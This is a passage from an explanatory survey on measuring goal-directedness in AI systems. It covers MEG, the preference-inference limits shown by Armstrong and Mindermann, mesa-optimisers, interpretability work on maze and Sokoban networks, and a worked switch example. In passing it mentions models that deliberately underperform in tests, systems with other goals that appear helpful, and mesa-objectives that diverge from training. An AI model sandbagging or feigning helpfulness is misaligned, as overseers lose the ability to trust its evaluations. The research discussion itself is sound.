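*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) presents a second approach, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). By this measure, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function U to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimising U predicts its decisions better than a uniform guess, which gives every available action the same probability.

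This hypothesis has to say how an imperfect optimiser behaves. For each level of expected utility that the system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. This is the policy with maximum entropy, and it assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. The observer then picks the level whose policy predicts the actual behaviour best:

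MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>m</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[Σ<sub>D</sub> (log m(D) − log(1/n<sub>D</sub>))].

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, and m ranges over the maximum-entropy policies for U. The sum is over all decisions D, n<sub>D</sub> is the number of options in D, and m(D) is the probability m gives to the chosen option. E<sub>π</sub> is the average over π.

Their example is a mouse that can see whether some cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. For a single decision, the maximum-entropy policies choose each action with a probability proportional to e<sup>β × expected utility</sup>, where β measures how rational the mouse is. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives the two moves weights of 2 and 1/2, and so a probability of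 0.8 for the right one. In bits,

0.8 log<sub>2</sub>(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 log<sub>2</sub>(0.2 ÷ 0.5) = 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that succeeds three times in four scores 0.19 bits. Garrabrant's least disturbance gives the same value for that success rate when the baseline is the second argument of the KL divergence. The two measures agree because the maximum-entropy policy is the closest to uniform of all policies that do equally well.

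Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. If β were fixed, the score would depend on the unit of utility. With β fixed at 1, for example, the model assigns an 88 per cent chance to each correct move by a mouse that always finds the cheese, and doubling the utilities raises this to 98 per cent. MEG is zero for anything the system can't influence.

But MEG does not check whether a simple device would predict the behaviour equally well. If an observer treats each toss of a two-headed coin as a decision and lets the utility depend on which side lands up, the coin scores the maximum of 1 bit per toss. Orseau and colleagues' method would avoid this mistake, since a simple device predicts heads just as well. MEG in turn avoids mistaking the random walk for goal-directed behaviour, because the walk scores zero. An observer applying Yudkowsky's test needs both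 comparisons.

### When the list of goals is too rich

When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of possible functions and report the highest score. They tried this in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and heads for the top right, while a wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff along the top edge. They extended the goal from one square to four and measured agents that played optimally for each version. The scores are in nats, each equal to 1.44 bits.

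| Goal squares | Score for the true goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true goal falls as the goal gets easier, apart from a small rise at the end that the paper's text does not mention. More policies succeed at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence of optimisation. The scores in the second column stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's path better than the goal it was given, so the best-fitting goal can be narrower than the real one. In the first row, the search should have found a score of at least 37.8, since the true goal was among the candidates. It fell short because it adjusts a neural network step by step and can get stuck, so its results are only lower limits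 on the best possible score.

Another experiment replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones. With 10 per cent random moves, the score was 2.4 for the true goal and 26.1 for the best goal found. The score for the true goal depends only on how much reward the agent collects, and a few slips near a cliff greatly reduce that reward. The score for the best goal found can also reflect regularities in the agent's path. With 90 per cent random moves, both scores were below 0.1.

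The search becomes worthless if utilities can depend on the system's own actions. Any fixed sequence of ten left and right turns then scores 10 bits, because it is the single best way to satisfy a desire for exactly that sequence. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little by measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. They instead let the utility depend only on other things, such as where the mouse ends up. They also mention penalising complicated utility functions, as net bits do, which would cancel the 10 bits because the sequence takes 10 bits to state.

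If the observer restricts the variables and leaves out what the system is optimising, the score is misleadingly low, so MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none. They also note that MEG can't be calculated from a recording of behaviour alone, because the observer has to know what other policies would have achieved in the same environment.

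### A goal, its opposite and a fixed rule

MEG gives a mouse that always runs away from the cheese the same score as one that always finds it. β can be negative, so the best fit for the first mouse is a mouse that wants cheese but reliably picks the worst move. MacDermott and colleagues note that an observer could multiply the score by −1 whenever a system does worse than chance. The observer would then label the mouse as avoiding cheese, but would also be assuming that it isn't just very bad at getting what it wants.

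Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this difficulty is general. They divide an agent into a reward function, which states what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to infer both parts, and many combinations fit. For the mouse that always finds the cheese, three of them are:

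- It likes cheese and picks the best move.
- It dislikes cheese and picks the worst move.
- It wants nothing and follows the rule "move towards the smell".

A preference for simple explanations cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite, so it does not exclude the second description, although one might expect it to exclude both the second and the third. A programmer can turn the first description into the second just by swapping +1 and −1 in the reward function and replacing "largest" with "smallest" in the planner, which need not make the program any longer. The same change works for any agent.

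The fixed rule, a planner that ignores its reward function, is never much longer to describe than the simplest combination of planner and reward function that produces the behaviour. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns the shortest program for that combination into a program for the behaviour itself, and another short instruction turns that into the fixed rule. The same is true of a contrived reward function that rewards exactly the actions the agent takes. What counts as "not much longer" depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that someone could invent a language in which the sensible description is the shortest. They claim the result only for languages that can express these basic operations briefly.

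They also conjecture that the description most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the fixed rule or the contrived reward function. A reasonable description of a person has to include human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Specifying all of this takes many bits, even for someone who already knows exactly what a person will do.

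All three descriptions of the mouse predict the same moves, so the result is fairly harmless for an observer who only wants predictions. It matters to someone who wants to help the mouse, because the first description calls for more cheese, the second for less, and the third for nothing at all. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem showing that, whatever a helper does, its loss under some goal that fits the behaviour is at least half of the greatest possible loss.

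### Changing the surroundings

Watching the system in more environments resolves some ambiguities. A mouse that goes left might want the cheese on the left or might always turn left, and moving the cheese to the right will show which. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work which found that, if an agent always acts optimally, watching it in a wide enough range of environments reveals its reward function, except for the zero point and unit.

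That result assumes the agent plays perfectly. The mouse that dislikes cheese and picks the worst move will follow the cheese into every new maze, just like the one that likes cheese and picks the best move. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already assumes the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further tests cannot add information.

In practice, new environments count against the fixed rule. "Always turn left" fails at once, and "move towards the smell" fails in a maze where the mouse first has to move away from it. A rule that works in every maze must contain some way of solving mazes. Armstrong and Mindermann would still call it a fixed rule. Somebody who takes the intentional stance can answer that a rule for working out how to reach the cheese describes a goal, but they have no similar answer for the opposite goal.

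Changing the environment also helps with a weakness of MEG, which is that it measures predictive success only in the situations that arise. Two almost identical policies can therefore have very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might separate goals that keep predicting behaviour from those that just happened to fit it, but they leave this to future work.

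### Assuming or measuring competence

The other reply is to add an assumption about ability, that agents generally do better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the cheese-hating mouse. Kosoy's formula has this effect, because nearly every random policy does at least as well at the mouse's supposed goal, so the interpretation scores no bits. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that some such assumption is necessary. They call it a *normative assumption*, since it states what counts as rational and observation alone cannot supply it. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions.

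A poor assumption about how people choose can be worse than none. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often and otherwise make random mistakes, as the maximum-entropy policies do. But human mistakes are often systematic. If a beginner loses the queen to the same trap in every game, an observer who assumes that all mistakes are random will start to conclude that the beginner wants to lose it.

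An observer can sometimes avoid guessing by measuring ability separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave language models a task, so the goal was known, and asked how fully the models used their abilities to achieve it. Their measure is

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result).

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if the result was poor, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

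In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent, so the model should measure each block several times. To find out how well a model can measure, Everitt and colleagues also asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers using measurement errors as large as the model's. Two random blocks average 15 centimetres. If the simulated towers averaged 17.4 centimetres and the model's averaged 16.8, they would exceed the random average by 2.4 and 1.8 centimetres, and the model's score would be 1.8/2.4, or 0.75.

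The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not use their full abilities, even on tasks with five or fewer blocks. A typical failure was to take fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Motivational prompts helped only a little. Much more capable models have since replaced all eight, so the scores are of historical interest, but the method doesn't depend on which models are tested.

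The method assumes that the model tries its best at the smaller tasks. If a model measured carelessly when asked for a single height, the simulation would underestimate its ability, and careless work on the tower could then score 1. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem therefore remains, but it now applies to the small tasks instead of the large one. The assumption is easier to accept for small tasks, although researchers have reported models that deliberately underperform in tests.

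### Telling a goal from a means

Even a competent agent's behaviour may not show whether it wants something for its own sake. Yudkowsky notes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that people call a Toyota Corolla optimised although they attach little value to the car itself. They value what a car does for them, and they rank cars by that. An observer who knew only that engineers keep producing such cars could easily mistake the car for the final goal.

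MacDermott and colleagues prove that this mistake is built into their measure. Suppose that everything a system does to affect a result T has to pass through some intermediate thing S, and that once S is known, the system's decisions tell the observer nothing more about T. Then

MEG for T ≤ MEG for S.

The proof converts any utility function over the result into one over the means, S, by giving each state of S the average utility of the results that follow it. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so any behaviour that can be predicted from the first can be predicted equally well from the second.

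The means can even score higher than the end. For example, a rat might have a lever with three positions, of which only the first two release food, and always choose the first. The hypothesis that it wants food gives those two positions equal probability, which is better than a uniform guess by log<sub>2</sub>(3/2), or 0.58 bits. The hypothesis that it wants the lever in the first position predicts the choice exactly and scores log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.58 bits.

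The observer can distinguish a desire for food from a preference among lever positions by changing how the lever works. Suppose a lamp now shows whether only the first position or only the third will release food, and each is equally likely. If the rat follows the lamp, a desire for food predicts every choice and scores 1.58 bits. A preference among lever positions that ignores the lamp can at best give the first and third equal probability, so it scores 0.58 bits. The theorem no longer applies, because the food now depends on the lamp as well as the lever. But if the rat keeps choosing the first position when that position no longer releases food, the lever may have been the goal, or the rat may have a habit that it is slow to change.

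*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as AI systems become more capable, because a system with other goals may find it useful to appear helpful. Helpfulness would then be like the lever in the first experiment, and tests in which being helpful always benefits the system could not show whether the system values helpfulness for its own sake.

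### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Each of these methods requires the observer to choose a list of devices, a set of variables or an assumption about ability. Several recent papers conclude that there is no fact about goal-directedness apart from such choices. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue this for each of four conditions a system must meet to be an agent: it must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to what it encounters.

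Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. An observer could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. They illustrate the choice of goal with a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. An observer could call this its goal, and would need some further principle to dismiss that goal as meaningless. They call the four choices together a *reference frame*. Their argument is philosophical, and they say they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof.

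The broken thermostat is less troubling than it seems because, as with the two-headed coin, a shorter description predicts just as much. "It always sets 20 degrees" predicts as much as the goal does. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. But two observers who both follow this principle can still disagree if they consider different models. In Orseau and colleagues' experiment, an observer who allowed agents to change their goals favoured calling the object that changed from one balloon to another an agent, by 49 bits. An observer who didn't allow this would have favoured calling it a device, by 40 bits. The first observer's account is better because it gives the shortest message of all, but neither observer can rule out a shorter one.

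Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. One of their arguments is that every goal has more specific versions, and the behaviour seen so far may fit many of them equally well. A tennis player, for example, may want to win, to win by a certain margin or to win within an hour. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or merely to stop being hungry.

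Penalising goals that take longer to describe is a partial answer. If a mouse has only ever encountered cheddar, "it wants cheddar" predicts its behaviour no better than "it wants cheese", so an observer has no reason to add the extra detail until the mouse encounters another cheese. But the observer still needs a language in which to measure description length, and CliffWorld shows that a goal narrower than the real one can predict behaviour better.

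Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to MEG itself are weaker. They argue that in a maze without cheese, random wandering is indistinguishable from the best possible search, so every mouse is equally directed towards cheese. But they concede in a footnote that MEG gives every such mouse a score of zero, which is the right answer for behaviour that offers no evidence either way. Their example of two mice is a stronger objection. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, the observer has to model each mouse's model of the other, and the calculations quickly become too large. They recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations of many agents. They do not object to using the existing measures in practice, provided researchers state the assumptions.

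Samengo (2017) had already linked goals to observers in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*. Samengo describes goal-directed behaviour as convergence in an open part of the world, and adds that watching for goals is itself goal-directed.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) expresses mathematically the idea that a system's behaviour can have many permissible readings. Each reading describes the system's goal and beliefs together as an imaginary environment that sometimes sends a success signal the system cannot see. The reading is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the highest possible chance of at least one success in that environment. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the proofs.

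Every system has at least one permissible reading, because all behaviour is equally good in an environment where success is certain or impossible. Requiring an environment in which only the system's behaviour is optimal would exclude these trivial readings. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has a reading of this stricter kind if and only if it is deterministic. If an optimal system sometimes does A and sometimes B in the same situation, both must be equally good, so always doing A would also be optimal. A rock that always lies still therefore passes the stricter test, while a mouse that finds its cheese 80 per cent of the time fails it, so the test can't replace a comparison of how much each description saves. The theorem also has to assume unlimited memory, because a system with limited memory may do best by choosing at random.

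Their framework also shows how closely goals and beliefs are connected. Suppose someone has two darts to throw at a hidden target, which is on the left with probability 0.6 and otherwise on the right. A dart thrown to the correct side always hits, but the thrower never learns whether it did. The best plan is to throw one dart to each side, which guarantees a hit. After throwing the first dart to the left, the thrower has no new information and so should still believe the target is on the left with probability 0.6. Yet they throw the second dart to the right, as if they had learned that the first one missed.

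McGregor and colleagues prove that this happens in general. An observer can always describe an optimal system as updating its beliefs on what it has seen and on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, because its later actions matter only in that case. They also show how to construct a different imaginary environment in which each way of behaving keeps its original chance of success, but the system's beliefs update in the ordinary way. The behaviour fits both descriptions, so an observer cannot tell from it which beliefs the system has.

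## Looking inside the system for a search or a stored goal

Two systems can behave identically but work differently. Any method that measures only behaviour would give the same score to a chess program that calculates its moves and a table that lists the same moves for every position. Some researchers therefore define an optimiser by its internal parts.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known definition of this kind. Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it internally searches a set of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Talking to Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called his group's approach "very mechanistic" and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance and Flint's work as alternatives.

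A bottle cap doesn't meet the definition because it doesn't search for anything, although its designer did. Most neural networks that classify images don't meet it either. The training algorithm searches for settings that reduce the network's errors, but the finished network usually just turns an image into a label. Training can also produce a network that runs its own search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and call the criterion it uses in its search the *mesa-objective*. Programmers don't write the mesa-objective, so it may differ from the objective they used in training.

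Suppose developers reward a program for reaching the door of a maze, and all the doors in the training mazes are red. A program that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things will behave the same way during training. In a maze with a blue door and a red box, the first will go to the door and the second to the box. Someone who could read the criterion inside each program could predict this before running either program in that maze.

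Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

### Selection and control

Demski replied in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use the word "optimiser" for two different things. A *selection* process can produce any candidate, find out how good it is and try again, and only its final choice matters. Suppose a program plans a van's route from a depot through seven deliveries. It calculates the length of all 5,040 possible orders and keeps the shortest. The outcome space and the preference ordering are both written in the program. If no other order is as short, the result scores 12.3 bits against an order picked at random.

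A *control* process gets only one attempt and can't go back to try another path. A heat-seeking missile steers left when its sensor shows the target to the left, and it keeps correcting until it hits or misses. Each correction affects which corrections are still possible. To score the missile, an observer has to imagine flights that never happened. If a missile with locked fins would hit once in 1,000 launches, a hit scores about 10 bits, but a comparison with fins that moved at random might give a very different score. Demski therefore regards a controller's score as much more subjective.

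A chess program both controls and searches. It plays each game once and every move counts, but it chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations. Demski says that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. The search can succeed while the controller fails, as when the delivery program finds the shortest route on its map but sends the van to a closed bridge.

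| System | Tries many candidates | Represents its objective | Fits the 2019 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery program | yes | yes | yes |
| Chess program | yes | yes | yes |
| Heat-seeking missile | no | possibly | no |
| Thermostat | no | yes, as a temperature | no |
| Tree | no | no | no |
| Natural selection | yes | no | no |

Demski thinks systems become "agent-like" at some point before they begin to search. A plant, for example, achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings with no visible target stored inside it. He claims that the 2019 definition leaves out systems that might also be dangerous, not that it is wrong. He also suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

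### What a structural definition leaves out

Hubinger and colleagues' definition does not count natural selection as optimisation, because natural selection tries out many organisms but stores no ordering of them. This is the definition's most awkward omission. Hubinger and colleagues themselves compare evolution, though only as an analogy, to a training algorithm that produced human brains, which pursue aims of their own.

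The 2019 definition also excludes a program, described in the discussion of Flint's essay, that finds the minimum of a function by algebra, because the program tests no candidates. A general account of optimisation shouldn't exclude a method because it finds the answer without searching. The definition works better as a description of one important kind of optimiser, whose goal someone might be able to find and read.

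If someone ran a chess program on every position and recorded its replies in a lookup table, the table would win as often as the program and score as many bits of optimisation. It would contain no search and no objective, because the program did the searching before the replies were recorded. The difference matters to an engineer, though not to an opponent, because making the program play to lose might take a single change, from picking the best move to picking the worst, whereas making the table play to lose would mean rewriting most of its entries.

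### When success requires structure

Such a table could not exist for chess, because there are too many positions. This suggests that a system of limited size may need certain parts to succeed in many situations. Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, and Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on the question, according to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*. Altair tried to make the question precise in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024).

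Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent has three parts. A world model takes in observations and learns how the surroundings work. A planner proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results. A representation of the agent's values then determines which result the agent prefers.

To test the hypothesis, Altair imagines running every policy in a large class across many environments, discarding the policies that perform badly, and examining the rest. The environments must be varied, because if they are all mazes without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" always reaches the end despite having none of the three parts.

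Lookup tables would pass this filter, since a table can copy any successful policy. Altair suggests limiting the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every possible history of observations. If each observation is a yes or a no, a table covering every history of thirty observations needs more than a billion rows, while a planner's program need not grow with the number of observations. But the limit must be high enough to allow an agent, because no ten-line program will do well in every environment. Adding environments can also exclude tables, since a finite table has no rows for histories its author left out.

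Altair hopes to find a formula for the minimum agent structure a policy must have, given its length, running time and performance. He has not defined the degree of agent structure, so he does not yet call his idea a conjecture. It may be false, if some policies perform perfectly in the long run without agent structure. Dovetail would find that result useful too, because it expects capable systems without agent structure to be less dangerous.

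### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Later proofs address the first of Altair's three parts, the world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents given goals as instructions. They prove that if such an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out an approximate model of its environment from its choices alone.

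The observer offers the agent two incompatible ways to succeed and records which it chooses. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a version with very simple goals. Suppose a door opens on 30 per cent of pushes, but the observer doesn't know that percentage. A robot can press a red button and succeed if the door opens on the next push, or press a green button and succeed if the door stays shut for the next three pushes. The door stays shut three times with probability 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or 0.343, which is higher than 0.3, so the best choice is green. If the green button instead requires the door to stay shut four times, the probability drops to 0.240 and the best choice is red.

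If the robot makes both choices correctly, the observer can calculate that the door opens on between 27.6 and 31.8 per cent of pushes. A third choice, between two openings in a row and seven failures in a row, raises the lower limit to 29.5 per cent. Choices between longer sequences narrow the range further.

Richens and colleagues' theorem gives a limit on the error for an event of probability p:

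error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here n is the greatest number of steps in the agent's goals, and the agent's chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. With p = 0.3 and n = 101, the limit is 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often. For an event with a probability of 0.001, even the perfect agent's limit is 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so the agent need not have learned much about rare events. If an agent's goals concern only the next step, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

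Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, because they failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below 1/2, and to agents that can't see the whole state of the world. It applies even when every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can do no better than choose its first action well and then move at random, but the first choice still has to reflect the true probabilities. The theorem still holds because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can succeed without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be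 optimal without knowing the hidden world.

These proofs leave Altair's question open. They use only the agent's choices, so they apply equally to a table that lists those choices. The agent "contains" a model in the sense that an observer can calculate one from its choices, even if no component stores it. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with the model. The theorem also can't show whether an agent stores values of its own, because the goals come from outside.

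### Moving the cheese inside a network

*Defining agents*, another page from Dovetail, suggests that detecting an agent would probably involve finding where it represents its world model and its values. Researchers have done part of this in small neural networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

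Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They used three distances, including the distance from the split to the cheese, to predict whether the network would reach the cheese, and were right 82.4 per cent of the time. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4 per cent of the time.

They then looked at the network's activations, the numbers it calculates while choosing a move. Halfway through, the network has 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 in total. In 11 of these grids, the high values tracked the cheese's position in the maze. To test whether the network used these grids, the researchers replaced them with the same grids from another maze. The network's most likely move at the split changed in 40 per cent of 200 cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same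 place.

Finally, Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 numbers to 5.5. The network then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This control was partial, and it was weaker for squares far from the usual path to the top right corner. To measure the control, they removed the cheese and calculated the typical probability of each correct move on the direct path to a chosen square. The average was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per move, the chance of ten correct moves in a row is 1.3 per cent, though the network could also reach the square after a wrong turn. Real cheese attracted the network more strongly than either edit, so it must have had other ways to track the cheese.

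Mini and colleagues changed the network's record of where the cheese was, which they describe as retargeting a goal. An observer could equally say that the goal was still cheese and that the edit gave the network a false belief about the cheese's location. The experiment also found no search inside the network.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Better evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in component for predicting the results of moves. The network has three layers and performs three rounds of calculation before each move.

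Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner would keep track of two things for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Either value is "never" if the move won't happen. They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict these values from the 32 numbers each layer stores for a square. These probes did far better than probes given only the board.

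Together, the answers form routes of arrows linking boxes to targets. The network extends these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once, and sometimes replaces a route that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network wait for five moves, giving it 15 extra rounds of calculation, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

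To find out whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player had a short and a long route, and 200 more in which a box did. They edited the stored numbers to mark the short route as "never" and to point towards the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

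| Layer edited | Player's route: planned edit | Player's route: random edit | Box's route: planned edit | Box's route: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits often succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, with large differences between repetitions, so the 56.2 per cent success rate for boxes in the first layer is the weakest result. The third-layer result is the clearest, because random edits there almost never sent the box the long way. The plans also became readable around the point in training when the network began to benefit from extra time.

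*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network. The network stores future moves in particular grids, and the connections between these grids encode how each move changes a position. These connections form part of a model of the game, which the network learned without being given one. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

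The Sokoban networks come close to meeting the 2019 definition. The evidence is stronger for a search than for an explicit objective. Bush and colleagues infer that the network evaluates its plans because, in some examples, it abandons bad ones. They also found signs of planning in a second game and in a network with a different design, but they leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

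### What an edit adds to watching

A planner and a table that copies it get the same goal-directedness score, but editing them can reveal the difference. Changing one entry in the table alters its reply to only one situation. When Mini and colleagues held one number inside the maze network at 5.5, they redirected its whole journey. They had found a part of the network that influences many decisions, as a stored target would. Moving the real cheese would also have changed the journey, but it would not have shown which part of the network the change depended on.

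These experiments relied on knowing how the networks were built. Both networks keep the layout of the board, so the position of a number in a grid shows which square it refers to. Mini and colleagues used this to match their 16-by-16 grids to a maze of 25 by 25 squares, and Bush and colleagues looked for facts about single squares for the same reason. A probe can find only the concepts that researchers train it to find. As Richens and colleagues point out, it can also be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or in the probe. Bush and colleagues address that worry well by comparing their results with probes given only the board and by making edits to the network.

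Without such a layout, an observer could try thousands of edits until one produced behaviour that looked purposeful. This is the unknown-target problem applied to the system's internals. Specifying which of 32,768 numbers to edit takes 15 bits, and specifying its new value and the expected behaviour takes more. The remedy is again to fix the edit and test it on new cases. Mini and colleagues chose the size of their edit on one maze and then applied it to others. An observer who finds no stored goal learns less than one who finds it, because the goal may be spread over many parts, as the cheese's location was, or represented in a form nobody has thought to look for.

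## A worked case with twenty switches and an unseen process

In this invented example, a panel has twenty switches, each with a lever that slides along a slot between on and off. Every night, a process hidden behind the panel sets the switches, and in the morning an observer sees only their positions.

Before the first morning, the observer writes down the outcome space of 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 possible settings. As a baseline, the observer assumes that each switch is independently on or off with equal probability. The observer also lists 64 orderings that might matter, such as "the more switches on, the better", and promises to report the first morning whatever happens.

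### Seventeen switches on

On the first morning, 17 switches are on. There are 1,140 settings with exactly 17 switches on, 190 with 18, 20 with 19 and one with all twenty, so 1,351 settings are at least as good. A random setting has a 1 in 776 chance of being one of them, which is equivalent to 9.6 bits. Naming one of the 64 orderings takes 6 bits, which leaves 3.6. By the bound on net bits, the probability that a random setting does this well under at least one of the orderings is at most 8.2 per cent.

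Particle physicists make a similar correction when they don't know the mass of the particle they are looking for. The more masses they check, the more likely a random bump in the data will look like a discovery. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, distinguish the local p-value, the probability of such a bump at one specified place, from the global p-value, the probability of one anywhere in the search. For the switches, the local value is 0.13 per cent and the global value is at most 8.2 per cent. *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective* (2020) derives a similar penalty from prior probabilities. If the 64 orderings are equally likely to be the target, each has a prior probability of 1/64, which gives the same 6-bit penalty.

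The global value is below 8.2 per cent if the orderings overlap, because a lucky setting can score well under several of them. The observer can estimate the true figure by using a computer to draw random settings, score each one under all 64 orderings, and count how often the best score reaches 9.6 bits. Physicists do the same with simulated data that contain no new particle.

Either way, one morning is weak evidence, and the easiest way to strengthen it is to wait for the next. The observer subtracts the 6 bits for naming "the more switches on, the better" only once, however many mornings are counted. If at least 17 switches are on again, the two mornings total 19.2 bits, or 13.2 after the subtraction. Chance would do as well at most once in about 9,400 attempts.

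### An irregular pattern, once and five times

Suppose the switches had instead shown 11010001011100100110 on the first morning, with 1 for on and 0 for off, a setting that does not rank highly in any of the 64 orderings. As an exact target, it scores 20 bits. But describing it takes 20 binary digits, plus one to indicate that an exact pattern follows rather than the number of an ordering. The net score is −1, so the pattern is no evidence against the baseline. An observer who allows exact patterns has to add the extra digit to the orderings too, which would reduce the score for the 17 switches to 2.6 net bits.

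Now suppose the same pattern appears on the next four mornings. If the five runs are independent, they score 100 bits together. The observer needs 21 bits to describe the pattern, but only once, which leaves 79. A direct calculation gives almost the same answer, since the probability that the next four mornings match the first by chance, whatever it was, is 2<sup>−80</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>24</sup>. Even two matching mornings leave 19 net bits.

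Repetition has therefore revealed a target that has no short description. The repetition doesn't have to be exact. Only 21 settings differ from the first morning's by at most one switch, so a morning that lands on one of them scores 15.6 bits. Four such mornings score 62.4 bits, as long as the observer's list included an ordering by closeness to the first morning.

### Glue, springs or a controller

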